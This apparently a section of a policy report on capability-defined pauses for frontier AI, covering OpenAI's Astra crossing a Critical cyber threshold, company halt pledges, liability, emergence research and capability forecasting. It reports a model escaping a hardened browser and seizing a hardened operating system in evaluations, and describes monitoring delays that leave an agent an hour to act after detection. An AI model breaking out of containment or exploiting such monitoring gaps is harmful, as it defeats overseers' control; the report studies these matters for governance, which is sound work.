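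OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of writing exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI assembled a second set of 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on them, Astra found and exploited two other flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

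The company nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient for release. At first it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that the first users would include the US government and that the launch had been delayed by some weeks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI released a model built specifically to find and exploit security flaws. The model, released to vetted customers, was also rated Critical.

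A threshold that triggers safeguards is meant to work roughly like this. The safeguards do use computing power, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much as the activity it monitors. The threshold barely worked as a ban. OpenAI's promise to halt lasted only until it had specified better safeguards, which it did while part of the work continued. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases or limiting some work, but "neither is stopping". On 28 August, OpenAI restarted a run meant for future versions of Astra, four days before it confirmed that the existing version was over the threshold. A capability-defined pause set at Critical would have forbidden that run before anything else.

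Such a pause would also have had a drawback. OpenAI's researchers used the model released in November to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity and has begun to fix. A ban on creating Critical models would have left those flaws for someone else to find.

The case only partly supports MIRI's fear that discovery comes too late. OpenAI reported no harm from Astra in any of its three announcements. But the company adopted its strictest protections only after the model had the ability that called for them. Before 7 August, it did not require monitoring every time Astra used tools. So for some time, a model at or near the Critical level ran under controls that OpenAI soon afterwards considered inadequate. By the company's account the model was well-behaved, but that was partly luck.

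The sequence also shows that any written ban would have to specify whether doubt counts as a breach. OpenAI's results on 7 August were preliminary, and it needed another 25 days and further evaluations to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding. If doubt counts, a regulator could order a company to stop work on a model that later proves to be below the line, but if only proof counts, the company may keep training for weeks while it gathers the proof. OpenAI was able to act on a suspicion partly because doing so meant delaying the model, not losing it.

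### Promises to halt

Eight months earlier, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, had criticised the timing of OpenAI's halt. They work at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, and they scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. No company earned more than half marks for having a clear policy to stop development if it could not put adequate controls in place.

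OpenAI was one of four companies that scored 50%. The assessors mainly objected that its halt begins only after a model has passed the Critical threshold, so a model with Critical abilities and inadequate safeguards could exist before anyone detected it. They wanted a credible plan for pausing before such abilities appear. They also pointed out that OpenAI only had to specify the safeguards, not show that they worked.

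The first objection is a little harsh, because OpenAI had also written that a model merely forecast to reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development. But in the same passage, which Stelling and colleagues quote, the company said it expected to update its policy before any model reached Critical, and it had not done so when Astra arrived. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, and that most of it dated from 2023.

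The other three companies with half marks were Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Meta would stop only if its model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe, so it could continue if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. These scores measure written commitments, which a company can exceed or fall short of in practice. In August, OpenAI did somewhat better than its written commitments when it began pausing work before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold.

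Anthropic's original policy came closest to answering MIRI. GovAI explains that the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, so the pause was supposed to come before the breach. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

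Anthropic removed that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. It argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, it also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up hard commitments and relying on arguments that it found reasonable. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is. Its one remaining promise to delay development, which covers automated AI research, applies only when no competitor is close behind.

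Anthropic's stated reason is an argument against pausing alone, and if anything it supports a rule that binds every company at once. The history is still discouraging for anyone who would write such a rule. Two weeks before dropping the pledge, Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its AI research thresholds. Whether or not the two events were connected, a promise to stop becomes hard to keep just when it starts to matter, as models approach the threshold. Companies that found their own pledges too burdensome at that point would presumably tell a regulator the same about the law.

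### What to do with a forbidden model

A developer that finds a model above the line could delete it, lock it away, return to an earlier checkpoint or keep using the model with safeguards. The table shows how each remedy would apply to Heron.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete every copy | The model, and the chance that anyone steals it | The training method, the staff's know-how, and anything Heron has already produced |
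| Lock the weights away | Everyday use, including by employees | A file that someone could steal, and an owner who could change its mind |
| Return to the last checkpoint below the line | The two weeks of post-training | A model two weeks from the line, and knowledge of how to cover the distance |
| Use Heron under guard | Some misuse and some unauthorised actions | The model itself, in daily use |

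Deletion is the most thorough remedy, but it only delays a repeat. Heron took 7 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Its developer now knows which data and methods work and could repeat the run without the failed experiments. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the same result would take about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year later. MIRI's proposed agreement addresses this knowledge by restricting research as well as training. MIRI staff imagine inspectors checking large runs against a list of algorithms that existed before the agreement, so that they could detect newer methods. A capability-defined pause could similarly forbid reusing a recipe that had led to a breach, although engineers would still remember it.

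How much deletion helps also depends on the forbidden ability. If Heron has attacked only simulated grids, deleting it removes most of the danger. If the forbidden ability is AI research, the model may already have discovered better ways to train its successors, and deleting the model would not erase those discoveries.

Deleting a model at once would also destroy the evidence inspectors need to confirm the breach and learn why the developer's tests and forecasts missed it. It therefore makes sense to lock the weights away first and delete them after an examination. How safe that is depends on the company's security. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI and Anthropic 40% each for their measures against theft and escape, and found that OpenAI had described its security in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI says it has since strengthened its encryption and the protection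 of its weights.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint wastes the least. Heron's last pretraining checkpoint represents six sevenths of the compute and did not show the forbidden skill on the grid test, so its developer could keep it and train it differently. But the developer has already given it that skill once, with only 10^25 FLOP of further training. If the regulator counts further training as a fair way to draw out a model's abilities, the checkpoint may already be in breach. The regulator would then need to go back further, perhaps to the first or second month, and more of the training would be lost.

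OpenAI in effect chose use under guard as the remedy for Astra. Within the company, its monitoring system aims to raise an alert within half an hour of detecting suspicious activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have another half an hour to show that the alarm is false or pause the work, so an agent could carry on for an hour after the system first detected something. The released version has monitors that stop such activity automatically. In tests where people tried to trick it, it refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters back up those refusals.

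These may be good safeguards, but they can't be the remedy for a breach under a pause. If a company could keep a forbidden model by guarding it well, it would gain from crossing the line by accident and have little reason to avoid accidents.

### Whether the developer is at fault

Whether to punish the developer is a separate question. Under strict liability, a person is liable for a harm or a breach however careful they were. The law in many places treats the owner of an escaped tiger this way. Under a duty of care, a person is at fault only if they took less care than a reasonable person in their position would have.

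Heron's developer would be liable under strict liability and probably under a duty of care. It tested a checkpoint after each month of pretraining but ran no test during two weeks of post-training, even though developers know that post-training can add abilities. Suppose it had instead tested Heron every two days, found that the model failed all ten attempts at a grid attack on day eight but succeeded in four on day ten, and then stopped at once and reported the result. A court applying a duty of care would probably find no fault, but under strict liability the developer would be treated the same as one that had not tested at all.

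The case for strict liability is that the developer knows far more about its model than any regulator does. A regulator that must prove carelessness has to show what a careful company would have done, in a field where methods change every few months. The standard of reasonable care also tends to depend on what other companies do. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right, in the policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, to relax their safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without equivalent protection. If every company does this, the standard could fall for all of them. Strict liability does not depend on what other companies do, and it gives a company that cannot forecast well a reason to stop earlier.

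Punishing developers for breaches found after training gives them a reason to test badly, because most breaches will come to light through their own tests. OpenAI published its suspicion about Astra within a day, on preliminary evidence, when the law did not penalize the admission. It probably would not have done so if that had meant admitting to an offense.

Present law does little under either standard. California's SB-53 sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own published framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. At MIRI's price of roughly $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, Heron would have cost about $70 million to train, so the maximum fine for one violation would add about 1.4% to that cost. OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices match legal requirements in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework,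 and says that its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond those requirements. A company could break a promise to follow such additional practices without breaking the law.

A regulator could require any developer whose model is above the line to stop, report and give up the model, even if the developer had been careful. The model is just as dangerous either way. Fines would depend on care, with the heaviest for companies that skipped tests or hid results and little or nothing for those that reported promptly. The careful developer would still lose Heron and the perhaps $70 million spent training it. That loss is large enough to tempt some companies to test less thoroughly, so the regulator could not leave the testing entirely to them.

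## Do dangerous capabilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Heron failed three monthly tests in a row and then learned to attack power grids within two weeks. If dangerous abilities usually appear that suddenly, frequent testing gives only modest protection, since a model can be well below the danger threshold at one test and well above it at the next. If they build up gradually and the tests miss the early stages, better tests would give warning. Researchers have disagreed about this since 2022, and much of the dispute is about how to score the tests.

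### Predictable loss, surprising abilities

The dispute starts from an odd contrast described in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic. When developers increase a model's computation, data and number of weights together, its prediction loss (its average error in predicting the next token of unseen text) falls very regularly. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the fall is close to a straight line over several orders of magnitude. Engineers call this relationship a scaling law.

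Skill at a particular task does not always follow such a line. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion weights was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Those with fewer than 6 billion weights all scored below 30%, and the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

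Ganguli and colleagues compared forecasting a model's performance to forecasting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can shift quickly while the average barely changes. They said it was not clear when or why such jumps happen.

Four months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) named the jumps, calling an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore not have predicted it. The paper collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed at the level of guessing and then rose. In GPT-3, three-digit arithmetic appeared at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and arithmetic with four or five digits needed more than ten times as much.

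It is risky to conclude from a model's failure on a test that larger models will be safe. In the Word in Context benchmark, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google then trained PaLM, a model of broadly the same design, with about eight times the computation, and it beat chance. This showed that the GPT-3 developers' explanation was wrong, though it had been plausible.

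Wei and colleagues also suspected that scoring might explain some of the jumps. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, small improvements may not affect the score until the whole answer is right. They checked six of the tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers fell steadily while the scores stayed near chance. They still thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because they could not use the smooth loss to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

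### All-or-nothing marking

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed that suspicion into a full explanation. If the loss per token is ℓ, the model gets a token right with probability exp(−ℓ). If errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability exp(−Lℓ). For a five-token answer, a model with a loss of 1 gets 37% of tokens right but only 0.7% of answers. Halving the loss to 0.5 raises these figures to 61% and 8%, and two more halvings raise them to 88% and 54%. The loss falls by the same factor each time, but a chart of whole-answer accuracy is flat at first and then climbs steeply.

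Small tests also make the flat part of the curve look flatter than it is. A model that gets 0.7% of answers right has about an even chance of scoring exactly zero on a hundred questions. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore wrote more arithmetic questions for the GPT-3 family, and every model, including the smallest, performed above chance. They also rescored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make each one correct, and performance then improved smoothly with model size.

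"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of scoring rule can make gradual improvement look sudden. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give a point for the right answer and nothing for anything else. When the researchers rescored one family of models with a rule that gives partial credit, its jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported any, by counting a model as successful only if it classified every image in a set correctly.

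Stanford HAI's news article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about larger models suddenly acquiring unpredictable abilities. This went further than the paper it covered, which explicitly states that it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, dispute the case for smooth improvement in more detail. A model that answers 2724 to a sum whose answer is 9724 is wrong by 7,000, but a score that counts tokens treats this as a small error. They argue that some of the smoothness comes from plotting accuracy on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks gentle. They also point to tasks, including French-to-English translation and modular arithmetic, where performance jumped even under scores that gave partial credit.

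The example of the wrong sum can support either side, depending on what the score is for. All-or-nothing marking suits someone who needs the sum, because 2724 is useless to them. Partial credit is more useful for predicting whether the next model will be able to add, because it shows that this one gets most of the digits right. A regulator wants to know both whether a model can carry out an attack today and, if not, how close it is to being able to.

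### Abilities plotted against loss

Prediction loss might be a better guide than model size to when an ability appears. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They gave the models twelve tests at various points in training. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

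On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, MMLU, a Chinese counterpart and two sets of school maths problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to improve. Du and colleagues also checked MMLU and its Chinese counterpart with graded scores, and the turning point remained. One of these scores improved before the loss reached 2.2, but they explained that a model can get that improvement by spreading its probability evenly over the four options. This takes no knowledge of the subject, so the improvement need not be an early warning.

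Du and colleagues found a real threshold, but only the start of the improvement was abrupt. Once loss fell below 2.2, scores climbed gradually, so regular testing would have shown the ability growing. They also warned that loss figures aren't directly comparable between models trained on different text, and that larger models may or may not bring new thresholds. Berti and colleagues cite another experiment in which two models with matching loss had very different abilities, which matters for OpenAI's later proposal to base common limits on prediction loss.

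### Where the dispute stands

Many newer studies test whether jumps in ability remain when researchers replace all-or-nothing scoring with graded scoring, and some jumps do. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) also offers a reason why earlier studies disagreed. Two training runs with the same recipe can differ in their random seed, which determines chance choices in training such as the starting weights. According to Berti and colleagues' account, the experimenters trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on simple tasks such as counting and addition. Near the size at which the ability appears, the runs split into a group that learned the task and a group that did not, and the split remained under a graded score.

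As size increased, the chance of landing in the successful group rose smoothly, even though each run either succeeded or failed. A company that trains one model at each size might therefore see a sudden jump where another company, with the same recipe and different luck, sees a gradual rise. Nobody can repeat a frontier training run 200 times to measure the odds, and these small experiments can't show whether the same thing happens at that scale. If it does, Heron's developer could have followed its recipe twice and ended up with one legal model and one forbidden one.

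The amount of relevant training data can matter as much as model size. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, the model memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a critical share, it began to learn them. The change appeared in the loss, so the way the model was scored cannot have produced it. On this evidence, a developer who slightly increased the proportion of virology papers in its training data might greatly increase the model's knowledge of virology.

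By contrast, Sun and Wang, whom Berti and colleagues also summarise, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. They analysed 1,186 models on six of them and 4,569 on six harder ones, all from a public ranking of open models. Scores followed continuous curves with waves and plateaus, and eventually declined with size on some of the harder benchmarks. This is limited evidence against jumps, because an average over thousands of models from different developers would be smooth even if each family jumped at a different size. It does show that model size alone would be a poor predictor of a sudden change.

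Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think score curves can't show whether an ability is emergent. In their view, an ability is emergent only if the network has reorganised itself around some compact internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. Berti and colleagues agree, and note that researchers have looked for such mechanisms behind only a handful of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued. An inspector doesn't need to know whether a model's ability to carry out an attack is emergent in this sense, but someone who could find the mechanism might predict the ability before it showed up in a test.

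*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the sudden appearance of capabilities as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right that scoring methods created many of the jumps reported in 2022, but they were too optimistic if they thought scoring created nearly all of them. Most of the clearest evidence for real jumps comes from tasks such as counting or recalling invented facts, in models far smaller than those a pause would cover. None of these experiments tested whether a dangerous ability appears suddenly in a frontier model.

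### Thirty steps in a row

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a smooth gain in skill can produce a sudden gain in danger. Many harmful projects consist of a long series of steps and fail unless every step works. If each of 30 steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole project succeeds with probability p^30.

| Success at each step | Errors per 100 steps | Success of the whole task |
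| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10 | 4% |
| 95% | 5 | 21% |
| 97.5% | 2.5 | 47% |
| 99% | 1 | 74% |

A model that improves from 80% to 90% on each step of a multi-step task has halved its errors but is still nearly useless for the whole task. Improving from 90% to 99%, a gain of similar size, raises its success rate on the whole task from 4% to 74%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point with a score that rises steadily with model size. If a test records only whether that score has passed some level, its result jumps even though nothing in the model changes suddenly.

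*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* observes that all-or-nothing measures often track what people care about, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. The theft of a database is also all-or-nothing, so scoring attacks this way isn't an artefact that better research would remove.

The same arithmetic shows how much warning a developer might get. If a task has n steps and the error rate at each step is q, the whole task succeeds with probability (1 − q)^n, which is close to exp(−nq) when q is small. This probability reaches 10% when nq is about 2.3 and 90% when nq is about 0.105. The error rate therefore has to fall about 22-fold, or roughly four and a half halvings, for the success rate to rise from 10% to 90%. That figure is the same for any number of steps, although doubling the number of steps means the error rate must halve once more to reach any given success rate.

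If successive models halved their errors every four months, the success rate would take about a year and a half to climb from 10% to 90%, which is fast but leaves time to react. A single new model that cut errors tenfold, from 5% to 0.5% a step, would raise the success rate from 21% to 86% at once. How suddenly the capability appears depends mostly on how much better each model is than the last. Evaluators could track progress from the start by measuring the error rate at each step, but they would miss most of it if they measured only completed attacks.

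Real attackers can make a model dangerous earlier than this arithmetic suggests, because they can retry and can do the hardest steps themselves. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each of 30 steps, fifty undetected attempts give nearly a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with about 6% if the chance per step is 80%. With retries, the chance of success still rises steeply, but at a lower level of skill. An expert who needs a model for 25 of the 30 steps benefits long before the model can finish alone, so the danger from a model that assists experts probably grows more gradually than the danger from one that works without them.

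### Three recent records

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a test that allows a rough check of this reasoning. The test, called The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network, and Anterola and colleagues chose its 32-step attack for their cyber minimum. The model must steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the stages of the attack, which include scouting the network, stealing credentials and moving from one machine to another. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours.

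Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, The Decoder reported. Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, averaged 22 and finished three of its ten attempts, whereas Opus 4.6 never finished. Mythos Preview's seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, so even the better model often got stuck around the middle.

The steps are evidently not equally hard. If they were, and one failure ended an attempt, a model averaging 16 steps would succeed at each step about 95% of the time and finish the whole attack in roughly one attempt in five. Opus 4.6 never finished it, which could be due to bad luck over a small number of attempts or to a few very hard steps. Progress appears to stop while models are stuck at such a step, and a later model that gets past it may also complete several easier steps at once.

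A month after the launch, AISI evaluated Mythos Preview again, using a newer checkpoint. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, that checkpoint doubled the success rate and completed a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* says the results depart so sharply from earlier trends that reliable forecasting has become uncertain.

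Over roughly the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index rose steadily, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the recent rate at about 15 points a year, and a later Epoch AI page puts it at 14. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, rose much more abruptly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% the same day with another harness.

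| Record | What it measures | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results on many benchmarks combined | 150 to 167 in about 13 months |
| The Last Ones, average steps | Progress through one long attack | 16 to 22 of 32 in about two months |
| The Last Ones, completed attacks | Success in the whole attack | None to 3 in 10, then 6 in 10 a month later |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | One family of puzzles | 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months |

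These records are broadly consistent with Ganguli and colleagues' comparison with the weather. In the time ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by 62 percentage points, the index would have gained about seven points at its usual rate. An index built from many benchmarks can rise evenly while individual benchmarks jump at different times, so its steady rise is weak evidence of how fast any particular ability is growing. A regulator who watched only the index would have had no particular reason to expect the completed network attacks in April.

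Epoch found that even the index changed pace once, with the best score growing about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. A forecast that extended the older trend from that month would have been around 17 points too low by September 2026, or more than a year of progress at the newer rate.

These records compare successive models from different companies over time, and the companies may have changed the data, the post-training and much else between models, so none of the records tests emergence in the sense Wei and colleagues meant. They show how abruptly a regulator would see abilities arrive, which is what matters for enforcing a line, but not whether a company could have predicted them from its own smaller runs.

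### When, how strong and which

An ability can surprise a developer by when it appears, how strong it is, or what kind of ability it is. The dispute over emergence has mostly been about timing, but a pause defined by capability can handle surprises in timing better than surprises in strength or kind.

The size at which a capability will appear is hard to predict. Wei and colleagues describe a technique for teaching models to follow instructions that at first helped only models with 68 billion weights or more. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion, and then from one with 1.3 billion. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance where models more than twice its size had not. A regulator therefore can't rely on a table of the sizes at which each ability will appear. If the threshold for a pause is defined by the ability itself,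 the regulator instead needs a test for that ability and a rule that developers run it often enough.

Jumps in an ability's strength cause more trouble. Suppose a rule had forbidden models that add three-digit numbers correctly more than half the time. A developer moving from the 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 to the 175-billion-weight version would have gone from 8% to 80% in one step, far past the limit. The Last Ones shows how quickly this can happen, since a single model's success rate doubled between two checkpoints tested a month apart. The more an ability can grow between tests, the earlier training has to stop. Stopping earlier is a drawback, but the rule can still work.

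A dangerous capability can also be overlooked because it is expensive to use. On an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark, OpenAI's models went from 32% to 88% within a few months. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) noted that the 88% score took more than 1,000 times as much computation per task as the cheapest earlier setting, and cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. It calculated that, at the usual rate of progress, the price would take about five years to fall to a reasonable level. But by July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation had verified a score of 98% at $0.52 a task. A dangerous result achieved only at a very high price should therefore count as an early warning, and a pause threshold that ignored such results as impractical could be out of date within eighteen months.

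If a capability line is a list of forbidden abilities, it can't catch a dangerous ability that nobody expected. Ganguli and colleagues stressed that nobody may know a model has an ability until someone gives it an input that calls for it. They tried using language models to recommend products, which the models had not been trained to do, and were surprised to find that larger models did it better. That improvement may have been gradual, but nobody had noticed it because nobody had tested for it.

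Testing more often or stopping training further below the threshold doesn't help with an ability that nobody has listed, because no test or threshold exists for it.

Such surprises may be rarer now than in 2022. Companies test for biological, cyber and AI research abilities, and their tests probably cover the worst known routes to catastrophe. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* says that predictions and evaluations are likely to catch many dangerous abilities before release, but that larger models may have novel ones that go undetected.

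A threshold set on a general measure, such as a composite index, would cover abilities that nobody had thought of, but it would also forbid capable, harmless models like Plover. The alternative is to add each new danger to the list when somebody discovers it. By then one or more models would already have that ability, so the regulator would have to decide whether the new entry applies to them.

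## Can small training runs forecast what a large run will do?

A developer that wants to stay below a capability line has to estimate, before training a model, what it will be able to do. The usual method is to train a series of much smaller models, measure how an ability grows with training compute, and extend the trend to the planned run. OpenAI has used this method to forecast prediction loss for a model trained with 10,000 times as much compute as the models behind the forecast. Forecasts of particular abilities have covered smaller increases in compute. They are weakest when the small models can't do the task at all, which is when a regulator would most want a forecast.

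### Three small models and one large one

Suppose a developer plans a run of 10^26 FLOP, and the law forbids any model that completes a certain cyberattack in more than half its attempts. The developer first trains three small models with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, using the same design, data mix and training recipe. Together they use about 1.1% as much compute as the planned run, which at MIRI's rough price is a little over $1 million, compared with $100 million for the planned run. Each model then tries the attack 1,000 times with the same tools, and the three succeed 2, 10 and 50 times.

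The success rate has multiplied by five at each step, but continuing that pattern gives an impossible 125% at 10^26 FLOP. Forecasters avoid this by converting each success rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and equal zero when p is 50%. If the success rate follows an S-shaped curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the log-odds, so forecasters can fit a straight line to the three points.

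| Training compute (FLOP) | Success rate | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 | 0.2%, measured | −6.21 |
| 10^23 | 1%, measured | −4.60 |
| 10^24 | 5%, measured | −2.94 |
| 10^25 | 21%, forecast | −1.32 |
| 10^26 | 58%, forecast | 0.32 |

The fitted line rises by 1.63 for every tenfold increase in compute. It predicts a 58% success rate at 10^26 FLOP, so the run would break the rule.

The developer must also state how wrong the forecast could be. The large run is two tenfold steps beyond the largest small model, so if the true slope is 0.4 higher or lower, the log-odds shift by 0.8. The forecast then becomes 75% or 38%, on opposite sides of the 50% line.

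A slope error of 0.4 is common. If the smallest model had succeeded once in its 1,000 attempts, the forecast would have been 76%. If it had succeeded four times, the forecast would have been 38%. A model whose true success rate is 0.2% will succeed at most once, or at least four times, in more than half of such tests. Luck in testing the smallest model can therefore determine whether a $100 million run is permitted based on the forecast.

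More attempts would fix that problem cheaply, but finding out whether the line stays straight beyond 10^24 FLOP requires a larger model.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known forecasts of this kind are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the prediction loss of smaller models, where C is compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The smaller models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss on a body of its own code was very close to the curve.

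OpenAI also forecast something closer to a capability, GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them, and registered its predictions before training finished. It showed the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

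OpenAI forecast pass rates only for problems that every model in the series had solved at least once in many tries, because very low pass rates are hard to estimate. This exclusion matters for a pause because someone forecasting attacks on a power grid would face much the same difficulty, starting with small models that never succeed.

OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model reads about a bet and must judge whether taking it was right, given the odds. In the test question, the outcome doesn't match the odds, as when someone takes a foolish bet and wins. The prompt includes worked examples that are answered correctly but are misleading. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models that start at about the level of guessing and fall below it at around 10^22 FLOP. A forecaster extending that trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do badly,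 but it did well.

If Hindsight Neglect had been a dangerous ability, relying on the forecast would have let the run go ahead. OpenAI concluded that some capabilities remain hard to predict. It said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs began, and hoped this would become common in the field.

### Borrowing other developers' models

Few outsiders can afford a series of training runs, and developers of open models usually train only three to five sizes, which is too few for a reliable curve. In 2024, Owen fitted S-shaped curves to public models from several developers at once. But developers differ in how capable a model they get from the same compute, so models from different families don't lie on one curve.

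Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this problem by replacing compute with a measure of general ability. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and found that three weighted combinations of the scores explained about 97% of the differences between models, with one alone explaining nearly 80%. Within a family, this general measure rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. Across families, the log-odds of success on a harder task rose linearly with the general measures.

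Ruan and colleagues then fitted their curves to 47 weaker models, each trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and used the curves to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. The tests included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, among them multiplying two-digit numbers and unscrambling words. The predictions were accurate, and often showed where scores would start to climb even when the weaker models were barely better than chance. Predictions from compute alone were far worse. In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues also registered their curves in advance, and the curves remained accurate for 20 models released over the next few months.

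This is probably the best evidence that many apparent jumps are forecastable. But *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) points out a drawback for a pause. Predicting how a model from a new family will do on a hard task requires benchmark scores from that family. A developer could train small models from the family, project their benchmark scores up to the planned size, and use the result to predict performance on the hard task, but each step has its own error.

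Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods on 38 models, each time fitting a curve to older models and predicting newer ones. The best method predicted a model's general ability from its release date, then used that to predict its benchmark scores. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points on the strongest models. Predicting scores directly from compute gave an error of 11.9 points. Using compute to predict Elo ratings, which are based on users' votes between pairs of answers, and then using those ratings to predict scores gave an error of 19.7 points. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was small.

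Release date was a better predictor than compute, which is awkward for a regulator. Release date reflects better algorithms and bigger budgets across the whole industry, so it helps predict when some company will reach a given capability level, but not whether one company's planned run will reach it, since two runs that finish on the same day may differ a hundredfold in size.

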